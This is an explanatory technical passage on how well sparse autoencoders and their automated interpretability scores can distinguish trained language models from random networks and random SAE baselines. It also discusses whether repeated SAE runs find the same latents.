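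Heap and colleagues checked whether their settings explained the similarity. They found the same pattern when they repeated part of the work with a billion training tokens, with 16 to 128 latents per dimension, with 16 active latents instead of 32, and with five seeds on the smallest model.

One of these checks reveals another weakness in the auto-interpretability score. It used a deliberately poor SAE, trained on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. This SAE had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the full-sized SAE, yet its latents scored about as well. So the score does not reflect large differences in how much of the network an SAE captures, or the difference between trained and random weights. It is not completely insensitive, since SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored much lower in the later layers.

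### Why fresh token vectors bring the score down to chance

It seems odd at first that the control fails and the networks with random weights do not, since the control has all its trained layers and the random networks have none.

If the word "vegetables" occurs 1,000 times in a text, a network with random embeddings gives it the same arbitrary vector each time. The random layers then apply the same arithmetic. Context changes the result somewhat, but skip connections carry much of the original vector forward, so the activations on "vegetables" resemble one another. An SAE can fit a latent to them, and a language model can easily describe that latent from examples. One latent from the 6.9B model with random layers and embeddings was active only on "vegetables", and its description scored 0.96.

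In the control, the word "vegetables" gets 1,000 unrelated vectors. The activations no longer depend on which words the text contains, so no description of the text can predict them. As a result, the language model's descriptions of these latents are vague, typically some mixture of function words, nouns and punctuation.

The control's poor reconstruction also makes sense. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 262,144 latents has room for five per token, and one active latent would be enough to reproduce a token's embedding. The control's fresh Gaussian vectors never repeat, so the SAE can't reserve a latent for each one. By the formula for the best match among random directions, the best of 262,144 latents would have a cosine of about 0.08 with a new vector in 4,096 dimensions and would account for 0.6% of its variance. Choosing 32 latents one after another would account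 for roughly 18%. These figures only suggest how hard the task is, because the trained layers change the vectors before the SAE receives them.

The control shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give high scores to everything. But it is a very lenient baseline for judging a network, because any network that retains information about the current word will beat it, and a network can do that without training.

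### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed in kind even where the scores agreed. To measure this, they took the examples on which a latent was most active and worked out what share $p_v$ of its total activity fell on each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

It is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and grows as the activity spreads out.

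Take three invented latents. All the activity of the first falls on "vegetables", so its entropy is 0. The second has half its activity on "funeral" and a quarter each on "cemetery" and "obituary":

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

The third latent divides its activity equally among eight unrelated words, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. The second latent is plausibly about death and mourning, an idea that no single token expresses, but the third has the highest entropy and no meaning. High entropy is therefore interesting only if the latent's description also predicts its activity.

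The table averages the published sample from the 6.9B model, which has six latents from layers 0 to 8 and ten from layers 12 to 28 for each version. The entropies appear to be rescaled, because even control latents active on very many tokens have values near 0.5. They can therefore be compared with one another but not with the values in bits above.

| Version | Score, layers 0–8 | Score, layers 12–28 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–28 |
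|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Random layers | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Random layers and embeddings | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Step 0 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

In the later layers, the trained model's latents spread their activity over far more tokens than those of the random versions. In the full results, entropy likewise rises with depth in the trained model and stays low in the random ones. The trained latents also have lower auto-interpretability scores in these layers. The sample is too small to measure the gap precisely, but Heap and colleagues also report that the trained 6.9B model's scores seem to fall in its later layers. A latent for a broad idea is harder to describe than a latent for one word, so choosing layers or methods by this score alone would tend to favor the simplest latents.

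Plotting each latent's entropy against its score separates the versions better than either measure alone. Control latents have high entropy and low scores. In the random networks, the score falls as the entropy rises. In the trained model, some latents have both high entropy and high scores, such as one in layer 20 that is active on parts of surnames (entropy 0.64, score 0.90). Heap and colleagues regard these as the complex features that only training produces.

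They also say that entropy does not directly measure how abstract a latent is. It would be low for a latent that is active on "bank" only when the word refers to a river, even though detecting that takes context. It can also be above zero in a random network simply because a latent is active on several unrelated words. One latent there had a description that listed "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". The description scored 0.92, because a list of words can predict where a latent is active even if the words have nothing in common.

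### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why an SAE does so well on a random network. The input may already be a sum of a few sparse features, and random layers may preserve that structure. Or the random layers may create sparse structure that the input lacks.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be a long vector of features that are mostly near zero, and let a matrix $D$ squeeze it into fewer dimensions, with a little noise:

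$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The features $\mathbf{z}$ are unchanged except for their directions, which are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$, so an SAE trained on the result has just as much sparse structure to find. This argument no longer applies when the network has a ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested that case. They represented three sparse features in two dimensions, where the points form arms along the feature directions, and passed the points through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. The arms survived, with fewer points between them than before, which hints that the network created sparse structure as well as preserving it.

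A larger experiment used 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With a suitable sparsity penalty, an SAE trained on these inputs recovered the true features almost perfectly. The true directions are unknown at the output of a random two-layer network, so Heap and colleagues measured how sparse the SAE's code could be at a given explained variance. The inputs allowed much sparser codes than Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At the network's output, this advantage over the noise nearly vanished. Random layers seem to make their outputs fairly sparse regardless of the input.

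In the same test, GloVe vectors, an older set of learned word representations, had a smaller advantage over matching noise than the artificial features did. Both the vectors and the noise allowed sparser codes after passing through the random network.

These results suggest that random networks create sparsity, but the measure is indirect. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and an SAE needs fewer latents when most of the variance lies in a few directions, even if the data contain no sparse features. Some of the apparent new sparsity may come from this uneven stretching.

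For transformers, preservation is probably enough to explain most of the findings. Each position holds exactly one token out of about 50,000, so the token's embedding, trained or random, fits the toy formula with a single active feature. Random layers only have to leave the token recognisable. The control is also some evidence against creation, because its layers receive vectors with no sparse structure and the SAEs reconstruct the result badly. But those layers are trained, and their input is unlike anything in training, so they may not behave like random layers. Combining random layers with fresh token vectors would be a more direct test, but none of the five versions does this. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

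### Tests on which random networks do worse

An early experiment by Bricken and colleagues showed that automated scores can mislead. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a new SAE on it, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median automated score than the trained model's. The shuffled model had more single-token latents, for which the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of the strongest examples. These latents were also more strictly tied to their token than those in the trained model, which made them trivial to describe. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

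Human ratings favoured the trained model. The rater scored latents on a 14-point scale, with up to three points for whether a latent's effect on the model's next word fitted its description. For example, a latent for Arabic script should make Arabic characters more likely. Latents in the shuffled model got none of these three points.

Bricken and colleagues automated this test by giving a language model a latent's description and asking which tokens the latent should promote, with half of the candidates chosen at random. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50% for the shuffled model. This is stronger evidence than a description of when a latent is active, because the SAE is trained only on the activations, not on their effect on the output. Correlations in the text could produce a latent for Arabic script, but they could not make it promote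 Arabic characters unless the later weights had learned to use it. A latent's effect on the output is harder to calculate in deeper models than in a one-layer model, where it is close to a simple matrix product.

Board games make it possible to check latents against known facts instead of descriptions. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small language models trained on chess and Othello games. The input lists only the moves, so the network has to work out where the pieces are. Each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", is a property $g$ that is either true or false. They treated each latent $f_i$ as a detector that is on whenever its activity exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and defined

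$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t,\,i} F_1(f_i, t; g)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of properties. The $F_1$ score combines precision (how often the property holds when the detector is on) with recall (how often the detector is on when the property holds), and is 1 for a perfect detector. A second measure, board reconstruction, keeps only latents that have a precision of at least 95% for some property and uses them to predict the whole board in new games.

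On networks with random weights, coverage was 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, and board reconstruction was 0.01 and 0.08. SAEs on the trained game models did much better. Even the 0.27 may owe little to the network. If a property is true a share $p$ of the time and an unrelated latent is on a share $q$ of the time, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

About a quarter of the Othello properties are true at a typical moment, so an unrelated latent that is on 20% of the time scores 0.22. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 combinations of piece and square can be true at once, and such a latent scores about 0.07. Board reconstruction is the better test here because it requires high precision, which removes most of the score that unrelated latents get by chance.

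The clearest separation between trained and random transformers comes from a protein language model. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, which reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They compared the latents with 433 biological concepts annotated in the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and structural motifs. A latent counted as a match if its $F_1$ score for a concept exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. They calculated recall per region to avoid penalizing a latent that was active on only two key positions in every example of a long region.

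In Simon and Zou's SAEs for ESM-2, up to 2,548 of the 10,420 latents in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched any concept, though hundreds were still strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. The search covered about 4.5 million pairs of latent and concept per layer, so some chance matches might have been expected, but the threshold and the second set of proteins were enough to exclude them.

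These results probably differ from those for Pythia because of the tokens. An English word already carries much of its meaning, so a latent that only detects the word looks meaningful. Proteins use about 20 common amino acids, and it is hard to tell from the identity of one whether it belongs to a binding site. Similarly, the position of the other pieces in a chess game can't be worked out from a single move. Random weights score badly when the property depends on a combination of tokens. An equivalent test for English text would score latents on distinctions that require context, or check whether they still activate when the words are reordered.

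### Is the SAE describing the random network correctly?

A defender of SAEs can reply that none of this counts against them. The activations of a random transformer do depend on the current word, so an SAE that returns a latent for "vegetables" describes them accurately, as it should. On this view, the trained and random networks score alike because the SAE detects this simple property in both.

This reply is right about single-token latents, and Heap and colleagues largely accept it in the final version of their paper. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, only that high average scores are not evidence of learned computation. But anyone who makes this reply must also give up the inference that made the scores attractive. If a latent can be accurate and easy to describe in a network that has learned nothing, then those properties do not show that a network has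 learned the concept.

The defence is weaker for latents such as the one for "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". Random embeddings of 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, and even the closest pair has a cosine of only about 0.10. The four words therefore started with no common direction, and nothing in random layers would bring these particular words together. The grouping more likely comes from the SAE's training than from the network. The latent still scored 0.92, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description of the network either. Korznikov and colleagues examine the SAE's contribution by keeping the network as it is and leaving parts of the SAE random.

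Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the random network too and reporting how the trained one differs from it, which is the most useful response for a practitioner. It is not surprising that a good share of a trained model's latents are single-token, because the model also needs to represent its input. The latents to examine are those with no counterpart in the random network, and an average over 100 latents does not show how many there are.

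### Transcoders, crosscoders and parameter decomposition

Heap and colleagues tested only SAEs, so their results don't settle whether newer tools can distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. Work on those tools has often used other comparisons.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing its input. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which transcoders had higher interpretability scores than SAEs on average, and it compares several kinds using fuzzing scores. Random Pythia models also did well on fuzzing, so these scores don't show how much of the advantage depends on what the network has learned. A transcoder on a random network could also have latents that are active on single words, but their effects on the layer's output would be arbitrary. Scoring these effects as well as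 the activity would be a better test.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoder latents with the network's own neurons and reports that many latents are close copies of a neuron. In one experiment on Gemma 3 4B, 69% of latents had no close match even though the transcoder was initialized from the network's neurons. The median activation frequency of the matching latents was 14 times that of the rest. This comparison tests whether the transcoder adds anything to a list of neurons, but not whether the network has learned anything, since a transcoder could also copy the neurons of a random network.

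Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once, so they can be used to compare models directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains them on pairs of checkpoints from one training run, such as a language model after 128 million and after 1 billion tokens. Both checkpoints process the same text, so the text alone can't explain a latent that matters only in the later one. But the earlier checkpoint is already partly trained, so a latent that the two share could come from early training or from the text. Comparing a trained model with its own random initialization (step 0) would help distinguish these two sources.

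Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. If the method selects parts by how much they affect the output on particular texts, the words in those texts could make even a random network's parts look specialised.

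## Does a trained sparse autoencoder beat one with random parts?

A trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations better than one with a random encoder or decoder, but on other common scores the difference is often much smaller. Korznikov and colleagues compared the two by keeping the trained language model and holding part of the SAE at or near random values, which is the reverse of the experiments on random networks. In February 2026 they concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model. In a later version of the paper, they conclude only that the usual scores cannot show whether an SAE has done so. The later conclusion fits the evidence better, partly because the baseline that comes closest to a trained SAE can still learn a good deal.

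### Recovering planted features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations built from features of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ in 100 dimensions and added up a few at a time:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at once. In the constant setting, every feature is active with probability 0.00625. In the variable setting, the probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, because the latents of real SAEs also vary widely in how often they are active.

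Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matches the data exactly. The architectures were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors get more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself.

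A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.40, according to the formula for chance matches.

Explained variance did not indicate which SAE had recovered the most features. In the constant setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered three, Matryoshka recovered one, and JumpReLU did no better, but these three SAEs still explained roughly 67% of the variance. In the variable setting, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

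The 7–9% figure understates how much feature activity the SAEs captured, because they recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Based on the distribution of probabilities, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. TopK therefore missed more than half of the features, but those made up only about 1% of the activity. Missing them hardly matters for reconstruction, though it would matter a great deal to someone looking for a rare concept.

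The failure in the constant setting is harder to excuse, because all the features there are equally common. But the features are also very crowded. Suppose an SAE already has all the true directions. Projecting an activation vector onto an active feature's direction gives about 1, plus interference from the other active features with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. Projecting it onto an inactive feature's direction gives only interference, which exceeds 1 about 1.3% of the time. So about 40 inactive features look at least as strong as a typical active one, although only 20 features are active.

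The same calculation for 160 active features out of 73,728 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions gives only about five false candidates. The artificial data have a realistic ratio of features to dimensions, but they may be much harder to decompose than real activations if real features spread over most of the dimensions.

### A more realistic synthetic test

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features are active independently of one another, unlike those of a real network. They argued that adding correlations was unlikely to help the SAEs, and later reran the four architectures on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with correlated features. It also includes hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an architecture that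 fails on data made from sparse directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

The rerun measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. It used 20 or 100 active latents ($k$).

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
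| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues say these results confirm their earlier ones. They do confirm that high explained variance doesn't guarantee good recovery, since BatchTopK explains 80% of the variance with a recovery of only 0.32. But ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Better reconstruction therefore usually came from a better dictionary in this test. The first synthetic test showed no such relation.

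Recovery may also depend heavily on the SAE's training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on the same benchmark with its recommended settings. The average cosine between matched latents and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table's, because Chanin paired each latent with a different feature, which left most of the 16,384 features out of the average.

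### Three partly random SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activations. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
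- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start at random values and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has gone too far.

All three learn something. With a frozen decoder, for example, the encoder still has about 170 million trainable weights for learning when each latent should be active. The random directions can also contain information about the model. For the Frozen Decoder, the main comparisons use directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations, because these did better than uniformly random ones, raising explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 with BatchTopK.

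The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Within each comparison, the SAEs had the same starting weights, data order and training settings. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
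| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing picks the one or five latents that best distinguish, for example, French text from text in other languages, and trains a probe on those alone. Random guessing would score 0.50. RAVEL, the causal editing test, tries to change one fact about an entity without changing the others. It replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

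The fully frozen baselines are clearly worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction. The Frozen Decoder leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE's 15%. The JumpReLU results are similar, with 42% unexplained for the Frozen Decoder and 39% for the Frozen Encoder, against 15% for the trained SAE. The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes much closer and equals a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU type, but it still leaves about 1.45 times as much variance unexplained as the trained BatchTopK SAE.

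Auto-interpretability scores follow the same pattern. The test used 200 latents per SAE and, as before, guessing scores 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Some of the frozen SAEs' best latents had descriptions such as "names of sports teams", even though training had barely changed their directions or had not changed their encoder weights. This can happen because similar passages have similar activations, so the passages that score highest on a random projection will often have a topic in common.

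### Does any baseline match on every score?

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieves all three results. The probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing, and the editing figure comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scores 0.66 on probing. Comparing a trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure favours the baselines, because the highest of several scores is likely to be high partly by chance.

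In probing with five latents, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.72 and the trained SAE 0.85, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder loses about a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that trained SAEs are better at combining several latents that carry different information about a concept.

With one latent, the gap between these two SAEs is 0.062. Given how much their scores vary between seeds, a comparison with three seeds each can detect a gap of about 0.07 at the 5% level, so a real difference of 0.062 would often not be significant. The interpretability scores come from single runs. Chanin scored one SAE several times, using 200 random latents each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01. With that much noise, two single scores must differ by nearly 0.03 for the difference to be significant, so we can't conclude from a gap of 0.02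 that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal.

The editing scores also need a floor. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but never changes the target. On layer 12 of Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore close to that of doing nothing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE. On layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the scores don't distinguish the trained SAE from the others.

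In one failed run on Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Since even a useless SAE comes close to the trained one on editing, the small editing gaps on this model are poor evidence that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

### How much freedom a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves

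A minimum cosine of 0.8 with a random direction sounds strict, but it allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{y}$ any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

$$\mathbf{v} = 0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{y}$$

which also has length 1, since $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so it satisfies the limit, and its cosine with $\mathbf{y}$ is 0.6. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore acquire a strong component along any feature, wherever it started.

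Among 73,728 latents, the starting direction closest to a given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it by chance. Turning that latent 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.68.

Several latents can do better still. If $k$ latents with unrelated starting directions all turn towards $\mathbf{y}$ and are active together with equal strength, the random parts partly cancel and the cosine of their sum with $\mathbf{y}$ is

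$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36k}}$$

This is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. An SAE with 160 active latents has room for some groups of this kind, but they use up latents that a free decoder could use for other features. This may explain part of the remaining gap in reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the allowed range of any of the 73,728 latents is less than $10^{-315}$. They infer that the Soft-Frozen Decoder's performance must come from nearly fixed random directions. The bound is correct, but it concerns a cosine of 0.8 between a feature and a single latent. By the standard of the synthetic test, the Soft-Frozen Decoder would recover no arbitrary feature. It can still learn directions that have a cosine of 0.6 or more with a feature, and this partial learning may explain the good scores.

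The Frozen Decoder is the cleaner test of whether an SAE needs learned directions. On layer 12 of Gemma, the SAE needs them for reconstruction and causal editing.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The Soft-Frozen Decoder was motivated by how little an SAE's decoder directions move early in training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with about 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of the steps, explained variance was 0.82 and the cosines between current and starting directions clustered near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues proposed that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a network reduces its loss while its weights stay close to their random starting values.

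If a finished SAE's directions were close to where they started, they would depend more on its random seed than on the language model. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's result of 0.79 shows that an SAE can get most of its reconstruction this way. But going from 0.80 to 0.86 removes 30% of the remaining error, so the last few points matter. The directions also turned noticeably between 5% and 10% of training, and these early measurements can't show whether a finished SAE's directions are still close to where they started.

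### Scores that ignore the decoder

Freezing the decoder can lower a score only if the score depends on the decoder. Chanin tested which scores depend on it by damaging two copies of a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One copy had a shuffled decoder, so each latent got another latent's direction. The other had a random encoder and decoder, with a threshold that kept the number of active latents the same as in the original.

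| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random encoder and decoder | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or auto-interpretability, because both depend only on when the latents are active. The Frozen Decoder's good result on probing therefore shows that an encoder can learn useful activity patterns alongside random directions, but it is not evidence about whether an ordinary SAE's learned directions are correct.

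The fully random SAE did worse than the original on all six of the scores Chanin tested, so training does affect these scores. But they are high even for the random SAE. The original SAE's probing accuracy is 0.358 above guessing but only 0.114 above the random SAE's. Random projections of the model's activations are therefore enough to get about two thirds of the original's gain over guessing, which is much the same result as with probes on random networks.

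Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder, but it has another weakness. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out an error $\mathbf{e}$, so that

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that replacing the activations with an edited reconstruction also deletes $\mathbf{e}$, so the measured effect includes both the edit and the loss of whatever the SAE failed to capture. For the Frozen Decoder, this loss is 43% of the variance. It could erase facts that the edit should have preserved, or make the edit easier by erasing part of the original "Paris". Adding $\mathbf{e}$ back after the edit would separate the two effects.

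A good score should also rank a perfect SAE above an imperfect one. Artificial data make this testable, because one can build an SAE from the true features. Chanin tried this with spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting latents removes a misleading cue from a probe, and found that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. In some versions of that score, the scores of SAEs for Gemma fell as training went on. Probing did better. With four latents, its rank correlation with true recovery was 0.76 for single features. But with 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, so the test no longer separated good SAEs from mediocre ones.

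### The revised conclusion

Korznikov and colleagues ended the abstract of the first version by suggesting that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". An accompanying summary called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". It also gave the synthetic result as about 9% recovery for SAEs in general, without mentioning TopK's 43%.

In the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Korznikov and colleagues limit the claim about synthetic data to three of the four architectures. They conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and offer the baselines as a protocol for others. They now describe the paper as a contribution to evaluation standards and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The work on random transformers went through a similar revision before it became *Automated Interpretability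 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

The numbers hardly changed between the versions, but the conclusion drawn from them did. If a random baseline and a trained SAE get the same score, the trained SAE may have learned nothing useful, or the score may not detect what it learned. The results on real activations don't show which explanation is right, though the first version in effect assumed one of them. Only the synthetic test shows directly that an SAE has missed features, and its result depends strongly on the architecture and the data.

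The suggested protocol is to train all three baselines with the candidate's data and settings, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each score separately instead of declaring a pass or fail. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the three baselines add roughly a day and a half of computing per seed. Korznikov and colleagues leave open how to build equivalent baselines for transcoders and crosscoders.

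### Later comparisons with random dictionaries

Some newer work instead tests SAEs where the true features are known. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces BeFOND, an SAE method that refines its code over several steps for each activation vector, and tracks how well it recovers the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench. It also gives a reason not to rely on probing alone, since a rough code is apparently good enough for a probe. On Gemma, probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while the editing score generally improved with more steps.

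Counting false alarms can also separate an SAE from a random dictionary. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAE latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, and compares them with the model's own neurons and with random directions. A language model writes passages based on each feature's name, and the feature should be active on them. The percentage of these passages on which the feature was strongly active did not distinguish the three sets, because neurons and random directions are active on almost any text. On passages written for a different feature's name, neurons and random directions were strongly active 36–66% of the time, compared with 2–4% for the SAE's latents.

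## Do repeated runs with different seeds find the same components?

Repeated runs with different seeds usually find only some of the same components. When researchers train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same activations with different seeds, the share of latents that recur ranges from under 4% to over 80%, depending on the type of SAE, its size, its training and the definition of a match. A recurring latent may still come from the method or the text rather than the network, and a real feature can be missing from many runs.

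### Three kinds of repetition

Rerunning the decomposition with a new seed changes only the random choices in the SAE's training, while the network and its activations stay fixed. Comparing the runs measures how much the result depends on where training began. The comparison is uninformative for a method with no random step. For example, principal component analysis gives exactly the same components each time it is applied to the same sample, even if that sample is pure noise.

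Repeating the decomposition on a new sample of data tests whether a component depends on the particular examples. Principal component analysis of noise would fail this test, because the first component would point in a different direction in each sample.

Changing the network's seed means retraining the language model from different starting weights. This takes the most compute, and it tests whether training on this text tends to produce the component in any network. A component can be a real part of one network and absent from another, so failing to find it in a retrained network does not count against the decomposition.

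### Matching latents between runs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair them up, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose runs A and B each have three latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
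| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, and B3 is the nearest neighbour of A3. At the commonly used threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in A have a match.

One-to-one assignment allows each latent only one partner and picks the pairing with the largest total cosine, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The best pairing here is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, with a total of 1.95. Pairing A2 with B1 instead would leave A1 with B2 and lower the total to 1.50. In the best pairing, only A1 now has a match above 0.7.

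The mean correlation coefficient is the average cosine over the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the $n$ latents:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{b}_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

For the example, this measure is 1.95/3, or 0.65. The same two dictionaries therefore agree by 67%, 33% or 0.65, depending on the measure. The absolute value in the formula comes from independent component analysis (ICA), where the sign of a component is arbitrary. SAE latents are never negative, so for SAEs the formula would wrongly count opposite directions as a perfect match.

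Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the share of matched latents in real dictionaries hardly changed when they switched between the first two rules. A cosine of 0.7 is far above the 0.15 to 0.2 that the chance-match formula gives for the smaller dictionaries in these studies. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one of the two dictionaries, and found that no pair then reached 0.7.

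The rotation also removes any tendency of both dictionaries to point along the activations' high-variance directions, so it can't rule out that this tendency explains the agreement. Comparing the latents' activity is more convincing. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03.

### New seeds for the SAE

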